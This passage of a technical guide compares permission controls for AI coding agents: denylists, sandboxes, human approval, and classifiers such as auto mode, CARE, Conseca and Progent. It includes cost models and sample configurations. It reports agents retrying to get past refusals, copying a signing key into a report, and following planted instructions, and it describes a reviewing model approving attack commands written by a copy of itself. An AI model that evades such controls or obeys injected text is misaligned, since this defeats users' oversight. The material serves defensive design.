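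The denylist did surprisingly well, given how many gaps Chen and Lin found in real ones. The two results are compatible because the benchmark's attacks were fixed in advance and did not adapt to the list. Completed work rose because the denylist blocked some attacks that would have damaged the files the user had asked for. For example, in two harnesses the agent no longer copied a signing key into its report.

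### Delay and token use

Neither company has published how long its classifier takes. OpenAI says it monitors the delay that Auto-review adds, and acknowledges that the feature is somewhat slower than Full Access. Anthropic says only that auto mode's classifier uses a small number of extra tokens per call. Since 7 August 2026, Anthropic has not charged for these tokens on its Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans. It planned to extend this to Enterprise customers and cloud platforms within about a month.

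In the Caper experiment, Wu and colleagues found that a model took a median of 3.3 seconds to review a command without a report of its effects. As a rough estimate, the 720 reviews in OpenAI's snapshot would take about 40 minutes at that speed, and reviewing all 10,000 actions would take about nine hours. Auto mode's first stage is probably faster because it produces a single token. A classifier answers within seconds, but a prompt can wait for hours if the developer is away.

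Refusals can cost more than the review itself. Zhu and colleagues recorded how many tokens the agents used in each setting:

| Harness and control | Input tokens without it | Input tokens with it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, reviewing model | 8.3 million | 22.5 million |
| Codex, reviewing model | 6.6 million | 9.1 million |
| Qwen Code, reviewing model | 11.0 million | 4.1 million |
| Claude Code, command allowlist | 4.8 million | 34.3 million |
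| Codex, command allowlist | 10.6 million | 10.7 million |

Each total covers 20 runs. In Claude Code, the reviewer nearly tripled the agent's input tokens while completed work stayed about the same, probably because the agent kept trying other approaches after a refusal. In Qwen Code, both token use and completed work fell, which suggests that some runs ended early. A few very long runs could account for much of the difference. Many input tokens are also cheap because the server has already processed them.

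The allowlist figures suggest that static rules can increase token use. An agent may use many tokens trying to get past an unexplained refusal, as Davidovich and colleagues also found.

People also spend time maintaining a static policy, and token counts don't include that time. None of the studies measures it, or the time a team spends describing its trusted services to a classifier.

### No direct comparison with a well-kept static policy

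No published study appears to compare a classifier with a static policy that a team has tailored to its own work and kept up to date. The tester study and the data on flagged sessions compare auto mode with manual approval. Zhu and colleagues tested static controls and a reviewing model, but on different tasks. The Caper experiment included the rule-based checker CARE, but CARE uses general rules that nobody had adapted to the test projects.

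*Ajar* comes closest. Its method measures how many unnecessary actions a defence would permit, whether or not an agent ever attempts them. For each task, it offers the defence calls that the task needs and calls that it does not. An unneeded call gets a weight between 1, for something like a harmless read, and 27, for an irreversible action that affects money or other people. The score, called over-privilege leakage, is

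leakage = total weight of unneeded calls allowed ÷ total weight of all unneeded calls

so a defence that allows everything scores 1 and one that blocks everything scores 0. The same paper separately measures how many ordinary tasks the agent completes with and without each defence.

| Defence | Leakage | Change in tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| List of the tools each task needs | 0.36 | Not measured |
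| Auto mode | 0.30 | −3.4 points |
| AC4A: a model writes a fixed policy for each task | 0.11 | −35.1 points |
| Progent: a model writes a policy and updates it during the task | 0.10 | 0.0 points |
| Permission Assistant: a classifier predicts what the user would permit | 0.08 | −11.3 points |

Auto mode was only slightly stricter than a list of tool names, but it refused at most 2.5% of the calls that a task was entitled to make, while AC4A refused 29% of the same calls. Among the four working systems, classifiers had both the lowest and the highest leakage, so leakage depends more on how a classifier is instructed than on whether one is used.

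The results for static lists vary even more. The list of tool names comes from the answer key, so it permits only the tools each task needs, yet it leaks a lot because it does not check accounts, files or recipients. A second list, which also specifies the exact arguments from the answer key, leaks just 0.002, but nobody could write it without knowing the answers. *Ajar* does not show where a team's real policy would fall between these extremes.

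The tasks come from banking, travel, messaging and office work rather than coding, so the comparison is limited evidence about coding agents. Auto mode also judged fewer calls than the other systems, because its agent did not propose all of them, and it judged each one with no earlier calls in the session. Its rules target irreversible, destructive or external actions, so allowing an unneeded read of the user's own files counts against it here, even though its designers meant to allow such reads.

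A team can collect some of the missing evidence from its own work. Soldani notes that Claude Code can export permission decisions and mode changes, with an identifier that links them to the user's prompt. A team could randomly assign comparable tasks to its static policy or to auto mode, then count prompts, completed tasks and harmful actions in each group. Few teams are ready to do this, since only 20% of the developers surveyed by Wu, Wermke and colleagues said they log or audit what their agents do.

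## Choosing and combining the two

A team can use a different control for each kind of action. A deny rule suits actions that nobody wants, and a sandbox suits routine work. A classifier suits actions such as deleting a branch, where the right verdict depends on what the user asked for. People can pay attention to only a few permission prompts, so a team should reserve them for actions where a mistake would do serious damage.

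### Sorting the actions

A team can start from the list of actions it would draw up for a static policy. For each action, it asks these questions in order and stops at the first "yes":

1. **Should the agent never do this?** Withhold the credential the action needs, and add a deny rule.
2. **Is the action acceptable whatever the user asked, as long as it stays within certain folders and hosts?** Let it run inside a sandbox with those limits.
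3. **Would a mistake be very costly and impossible to undo?** Write an ask rule, so that a person decides.
4. **Does the right verdict depend on what the user asked for?** Send the action to a classifier.

An action with four "no" answers needs a closer look, because the team probably doesn't yet know what it does.

On the first question, keeping the credential from the agent matters more than the deny rule, which blocks only the usual wording of a command. An entry in the classifier's `hard_deny` list can catch other wordings, but only if the model recognises them.

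Potential damage comes before context in this order because the right decision on many damaging actions also depends on the user's request. The user may have wanted to drop a table from a production database, but a classifier that misjudges the request could permanently destroy data.

| Action | Control |
|---|---|
| Read production passwords | No access, plus a deny rule |
| Edit source code, run tests | Sandbox |
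| Drop a production table | Person |
| Email a customer | Person |
| Delete a branch on the team's server | Classifier |
| Install a package the project doesn't yet use | Classifier, inside the sandbox |

A fixed rule should decide which actions go to a person. Vorwerck reports that, before auto mode existed, an engineer at Nuro built a prototype that left this choice to a small model. The model reviewed each pending action, approved the routine 90%, and passed anything sensitive to a person on Slack. This saves a lot of prompts, but if the model mistakes a sensitive action for a routine one, the person never sees it. An ask rule can also miss a command that is worded unusually, so the agent should not have access to the credential for the most damaging actions until a person approves.

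Some commands, such as `make clean`, can't be judged by a classifier or a static rule because the command text doesn't show what will happen. The team can test such commands in a disposable copy of the project, as Caper does automatically, or rely on a sandbox and backups.

### The expected cost of a check

A simple calculation helps to decide between a person and a classifier. Suppose a call is dangerous with probability p, and a dangerous call that runs causes a loss L. A reviewer with miss rate m then lets through an average loss of pmL per call. A person also spends time on every call, at a cost of c. A classifier has a false-block rate f, and each false block costs d while the agent tries again:

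cost with a person = c + pmL

cost with a classifier = (1 − p)fd + pmL

Each formula uses that reviewer's own miss rate. As an example, assume that:

- one call in 1,000 is dangerous (p = 0.001)
- a dangerous call causes $5,000 of damage
- a review costs $0.25, or nine seconds of work at $100 an hour
- a retry costs $0.50
- the false-block rate is 0.4%, as on Anthropic's own traffic.

In Anthropic's study with paid testers, people missed 86.4% of the dangerous commands and auto mode missed 11.0%. With those rates, the average costs per call are:

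person: $0.25 + 0.001 × 0.864 × $5,000 = $4.57

classifier: 0.999 × 0.004 × $0.50 + 0.001 × 0.110 × $5,000 = $0.55

Missed dangers make up nearly all of both totals. The classifier's false blocks add only a fifth of a cent per call.

An engineer would probably catch more than the testers did, so it is worth asking how good a person has to be. A person costs less than the classifier if

person's miss rate < classifier's miss rate − [c − (1 − p)fd] ÷ pL

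With the same assumptions, the answer depends heavily on the possible loss:

| Loss from a dangerous call | Cost with a tester | Cost with the classifier | A person is cheaper if they miss less than |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500 | $0.68 | $0.06 | No miss rate is low enough |
| $5,000 | $4.57 | $0.55 | 6% |
| $50,000 | $43.46 | $5.51 | 10.5% |

At a loss of $500, even a perfect reviewer would cost more than the classifier, because the review alone costs $0.25. A perfect reviewer becomes worthwhile when the loss reaches about $2,250.

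A reviewer who rarely misses anything probably needs more than nine seconds. If careful review takes a minute, c rises to about $1.67, and even a perfect reviewer is worthwhile only above about $15,000. At $50,000, a careful reviewer would have to miss less than about 7.7% to be worthwhile.

At the testers' 5% catch rate after 50 or more prompts, review costs $0.25 + 0.95 × $5 = $5.00 per call, the same as letting every call run unchecked. Moving harmless calls into a sandbox therefore not only saves time but also keeps the remaining prompts rare enough for people to read.

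Filtering out harmless calls also makes each review more valuable. In OpenAI's snapshot, the sandbox handled all but 720 of 10,000 actions. If 10 of the 10,000 were dangerous and all of them were among those 720, p would rise from 0.1% to about 1.4%. A reviewer who spends nine seconds on each call would then cost less than the classifier if the reviewer's miss rate were below about 10.7%, even when the loss is only $5,000.

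### When a fixed verdict costs less

The same method can compare a classifier with a fixed rule. Allowing every call of some kind leads to an average loss of pL per call, while refusing them all leads to an average loss of (1 − p)b, where b is the value of the work lost when the harness refuses a harmless call.

A flat refusal is cheaper than the classifier if each lost call is worth less than about $0.55 when the loss is $5,000, or about $5.50 when it is $50,000. A deny rule therefore suits actions that are dangerous and rarely useful, even if someone might occasionally have a good reason for them.

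An allow rule suits calls that can do almost no damage. At the assumed danger rate, it is cheaper than the classifier only if the loss from a dangerous call is below about $2, or about $13 if each check costs a cent. Few shell commands are that harmless on an ordinary machine, but many are inside a sandbox that holds no secrets and only a copy of the code.

Reducing the possible loss can help more than choosing a better reviewer. If a tested backup cuts the possible loss from $50,000 to $500, the cost per call with the classifier falls from $5.51 to $0.06.

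### How far to trust the figures

The example favours the classifier in one respect, because the tester study used clearly dangerous commands. Ji and colleagues measured a miss rate of 70.3% and a false-block rate of 31.9% on nearly identical targets. With those rates and a loss of $5,000, the classifier costs about $3.67 per call, and a person would be cheaper with any miss rate below about 68%. Someone who knows which jobs are their own could easily achieve a rate below that.

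In another respect, the formula favours the person, because it assumes people never block a harmless call. It also ignores the time an agent spends waiting for an answer.

The probability p is a guess and the weakest assumption. The comparison between a person and a classifier depends mainly on the product pL, so a tenfold error in p has nearly the same effect as a tenfold error in L. If only one call in 10,000 is dangerous, the results in the $5,000 row of the table become roughly those in the $500 row.

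The expected cost per call is also a poor guide when a single loss could ruin the company. A team that could not survive losing its customer database should make sure the agent cannot delete it, however small that expected cost is.

### Fixed checks first, then a model for unclear cases

Some systems combine fixed rules and a model's judgement within a single check. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, describe a checker for shell commands that calls a model only when its fixed checks give an unclear result. It works in three stages:

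1. A program rewrites the command in a standard form, for example by removing wrappers and decoding disguised text.
2. Fixed checks score the type of command, the files it touches, its resemblance to known attacks and its structure. CARE combines these into a score from 0 to 1, in which structure counts for 10% and each of the others for 30%.
3. CARE allows a command that scores below 0.15 and refuses one that scores 0.35 or more. In between, it refuses the command if one of the checks found strong evidence of danger, and otherwise asks a model.

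In one example, a command used `bash -c` to start a hidden script whenever the shell exited. Only the command-type check flagged it, with a score of 0.6. The total was 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18, so the command went to the model, which refused it.

Liu and colleagues tested CARE on 220 dangerous and 329 harmless commands:

| Checker | Dangerous commands caught | Harmless commands blocked | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
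| Fixed checks only | 75.9% | 1.8% | 0.3 ms |
| CARE, with a model for unclear cases | 75.9% | 0.9% | 2.3 ms |
| The same model judging every command | 67.3% | 11.2% | 45.9 ms |

CARE consulted the model on only 23 of the 549 commands and decided the rest with fixed checks. The model corrected three false blocks, all of them ordinary file copies between computers, which is too few to rule out chance. CARE blocked a larger share of harmless commands in unfamiliar collections, between 8.1% and 13.0%, partly because some of those commands had been chosen for their alarming wording.

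Adding a reviewing model to fixed checks made results worse on 600 attack commands written by another copy of the same model. Without any checks, 74.8% of the commands ran successfully. Fixed checks alone cut this to 37.3%, but adding the model raised it to 52.5% because the model approved commands that the fixed checks had flagged. Liu and colleagues suggest that the two copies may share the same blind spots. A team can reduce this risk by using different models for the agent and the reviewer, though nobody has tested whether that would have helped against these commands.

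The model in CARE can only lift a block, so it has the same trade-off as the second stage of auto mode's classifier. CARE doesn't receive the user's request, so it can't resolve the branch case. It is best at catching commands that are dangerous in almost any context, and a reviewer that reads the conversation can then decide on the rest.

### A policy for each task

A model can also make its judgement earlier, by writing rules for the task that a simple program then enforces. *Contextual Agent Security* (Tsai and Bagdasarian, 2025) calls this design Conseca. When the user makes a request, a model writes the rules and gives a reason for each one. It reads only the request and information that the developer trusts, such as usernames and the list of folders, and the program checks every action against the rules. Text planted in an email therefore cannot change them.

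In one example, the user asks the agent to answer urgent work emails. The policy lets the agent send messages only from the user's account, only to work addresses and only with "urgent" in the subject. It forbids deleting email, since the task doesn't require it.

Tsai and Bagdasarian tried Conseca on 20 file and email tasks, with five attempts at each:

| Policy | Average tasks completed | Blocked an inappropriate email forward |
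|---|---|---|
| None | 14.0 | No |
| Fixed: everything except deletion | 12.2 | No |
| Fixed: no changes at all | 0 | Yes |
| Conseca | 12.0 | Yes |

Conseca completed about as many tasks as the loose fixed policy, while blocking an email forward that the loose policy allowed. It permitted the same forward when the user had asked the agent to carry out tasks from urgent emails. But the experiment is a small proof of concept, and the fixed policies were easy to beat. All 20 tasks required changes, so a policy that forbids changes could not complete any of them.

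A policy written at the start can't reflect what the agent learns later. If the user says "do what my manager's email asks", Conseca's model has to write the rules without reading the email.

Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, address this by letting a model update the policy during the task. Planted text could then trick the model into loosening the policy, so Progent compares each new version with the old one. If A(P) is the set of calls that policy P allows, Progent applies a new policy P′ automatically only when

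A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

which means that the new policy allows nothing the old one refused. A solver, a program that checks logical formulas, decides whether this holds. Any update that would allow a new call needs approval.

For the request to delete `feature/login`, the first policy could allow exactly that deletion. For "clean up old branches", it could allow the agent only to list branches. Deleting the branches the agent then chose would require a wider policy, which the user would have to approve.

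Progent reduced the success rate of prompt injections from 39.9% to 1.0% on AgentDojo, a set of banking, messaging, travel and office tasks, and from 70.3% to 3.9% on another benchmark, ASB. The agents completed about as many ordinary tasks as they did without it.

Those results come from a setting that approved every wider policy automatically, so they do not depend on a careful user. Most of the protection came from the first policy, which cut the attack success rate on AgentDojo to 2.5% without any updates. When a person reviewed the first policy and each wider one, the rate fell to zero, and only 6% of updates needed approval.

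The guarantee only prevents the policy from becoming looser without approval, and doesn't ensure that the policy was right to begin with. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) points out that Progent's protection depends heavily on correct and complete rules, and that planted text may cause an update to relax them. In the version with the solver, an approver can stop such an update, but automatic approval would let it through.

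Neither system has shown the same results on coding work. Their rules work best when a tool has separate fields, such as the recipient of an email. A shell command is a single string, so its rules have to match patterns in the text. Progent blocks any call that no rule allows, so it is more likely to block a safe command with unexpected wording than to let a harmful one through. It would still allow `make clean` if the task needed a build, whatever the Makefile contained.

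*Ajar* gives some reason to prefer policies that can change. In its comparison, Progent, which allows such changes, reduced the number of tasks the agent completed by far less than AC4A, whose policies stay fixed. Other differences between the two systems may explain part of that gap.

### A developer's laptop

Under the JavaScript team's original policy, the implementer's developer had to approve every push and every `rm` command. Pushes and deletions are good candidates for a classifier because whether one is right usually depends on the request, and most mistakes on a laptop waste hours rather than thousands of dollars.

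The team keeps the sandbox, the allow rules, the deny rules and the narrow Git token. It removes the two ask rules, because they would still prompt in auto mode, and also removes the setting that disabled auto mode. The new entries in the managed file are:

```json
{
  "permissions": {
    "defaultMode": "auto"
  },
  "autoMode": {
    "environment": ["$defaults",
      "Trusted Git server: git.example.com"],
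    "hard_deny": ["$defaults",
      "Never rewrite the history of a branch that other people use"]
  }
}
```

The Git server should also refuse force pushes to shared branches, since the second entry depends on the classifier's judgement. Branch deletions can go to the classifier because the team can usually recover a deleted branch from a colleague's copy. If the server holds the only copy of important work, the team should back up that work or restore the ask rule.

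Engineers at Nuro use a similar combination, with deny rules for recursive deletions and the classifier for less clear-cut actions.

### An unattended build job

Suppose the team adds an agent that builds the project every night and repairs whatever the day's changes broke. Nobody is there to answer a prompt, so an ask rule would only delay or refuse the call. The work is also predictable, which makes a static policy practical:

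- The agent runs in `dontAsk` mode, in a container that the build system deletes afterwards.
- Allow rules cover `Edit(src/**)`, `Bash(npm ci)`, `Bash(npm run build)` and `Bash(npm test)`.
- The sandbox can reach only the package registry.
- The agent has no Git token. A fixed script outside its control saves the changes for a person to review in the morning.

The agent can't edit `package.json`, so it can't change which scripts the three `npm` commands start. It may still be able to change the code those scripts run, so the container must not hold anything valuable.

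For a less predictable job, such as Nuro's overnight research, auto mode works better than a long allow list, but the job should still run in a container. Anthropic still recommended isolated environments when it released auto mode. The job also needs its own time or cost limit.

A team can choose between a classifier and static rules by running the static rules for a week. If most of the calls the rules refuse are harmless and necessary, and new ones appear every night, the work is too varied for a fixed list.

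### Production infrastructure

A classifier would add little to the release agent, because a person approves each release beforehand and the deployment script is the only command that can reach production.

Repairing a fault in production is harder, because nobody knows in advance which commands the repair will need. The agent can investigate with a read-only credential. Any change should require a separate credential and, as Anthropic advises for high-stakes changes, human review.

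The reviewer should see what a command will change, as well as the command itself. With Terraform, a tool that manages cloud servers, `terraform plan -out=repair.plan` saves a list of proposed changes, and `terraform apply repair.plan` makes those changes. A person can read the list before approving the second command.

A team can also require approval from both a model and a person. In Claude Code, a hook can send the proposed call to a model and refuse it if the model objects. An ask rule then sends any call the model allows to the person. The testers in Anthropic's study caught so few of the classifier's misses that, with them, the extra prompt would pay for itself only if the potential loss exceeded about $44,000. If an attentive person caught half of those misses, the threshold would fall to about $4,500.

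| Tool call | Laptop | Nightly build | Release agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| `npm test` | Runs | Runs | Runs |
| Edit `src/login.js` | Runs | Runs | Tool absent |
| `git push origin feature/login` | Classifier decides | Refused | Refused |
| `git push origin --delete feature/login` | Classifier decides | Refused | Refused |
| `/opt/release/deploy production` | Refused | Refused | Runs after a person approves the release |

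### What to log

A team can't tell whether this division works without a record of the decisions. For each tool call, the log should contain:

- the full call, the time, the session and the user's request
- the permission mode, and the versions of the harness and the policy
- what decided the call: a rule, the sandbox, a classifier or a person
- the verdict and any reason given
- any retry, override or later repair.

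Timeouts need their own category in the log. OpenAI reports them separately from denials because a slow review isn't evidence that an action is dangerous. The log also has to include calls that ran, since dangerous calls that were wrongly allowed don't appear in a record of denials.

Codex keeps transcripts of Auto-review sessions in `~/.codex/sessions`, and OpenAI suggests asking Codex to analyse them before changing the policy. The menu for overriding denials lists at most ten recent denials, so it can't replace a full log. The team should copy its logs to a place where the agent can't change them, and restrict who can read them, because commands and their output can contain passwords.

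### Signs that the system is failing

Four trends deserve regular attention:

| Sign | Likely cause | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Allow rules grow in number or breadth | Routine commands still prompt | Replace broad rules with narrow ones, or adjust the sandbox |
| The same action meets repeated denials | The reviewer lacks a fact, or the agent keeps pursuing something forbidden | Label a sample of the denials before changing anything |
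| Users often override denials | The policy is too strict, or people approve without reading | Check whether the overridden actions were harmless |
| More sessions use bypass mode | The controls cost too much time | Find out which prompts or refusals drove people to it |

If a team's weekly denials jump from about 40 to 400, the classifier may have changed, the team may have started using a service the classifier doesn't know, or an agent may have read planted instructions and be repeatedly trying to follow them. Loosening the policy would help in the first two cases but make the third much worse.

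When the denied actions are harmless, the first step in Codex is to adjust the sandbox. In auto mode, the first step is usually to describe the trusted service in `environment`.

The use of bypass mode is the clearest sign that people find the controls too burdensome. At Gusto, approval fatigue was pushing engineers towards it before the company adopted auto mode. An administrator can disable bypass mode, but frustrated users may then find other ways around the controls, such as excluding more commands from the sandbox or doing more work in another coding tool.

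Having no denials at all is also worth investigating, because it may mean that the agents are behaving well or that a broad allow rule is keeping calls from reaching the classifier. The team can check by regularly asking an agent in a disposable project to do something the policy should block, such as sending a dummy password to a test server.
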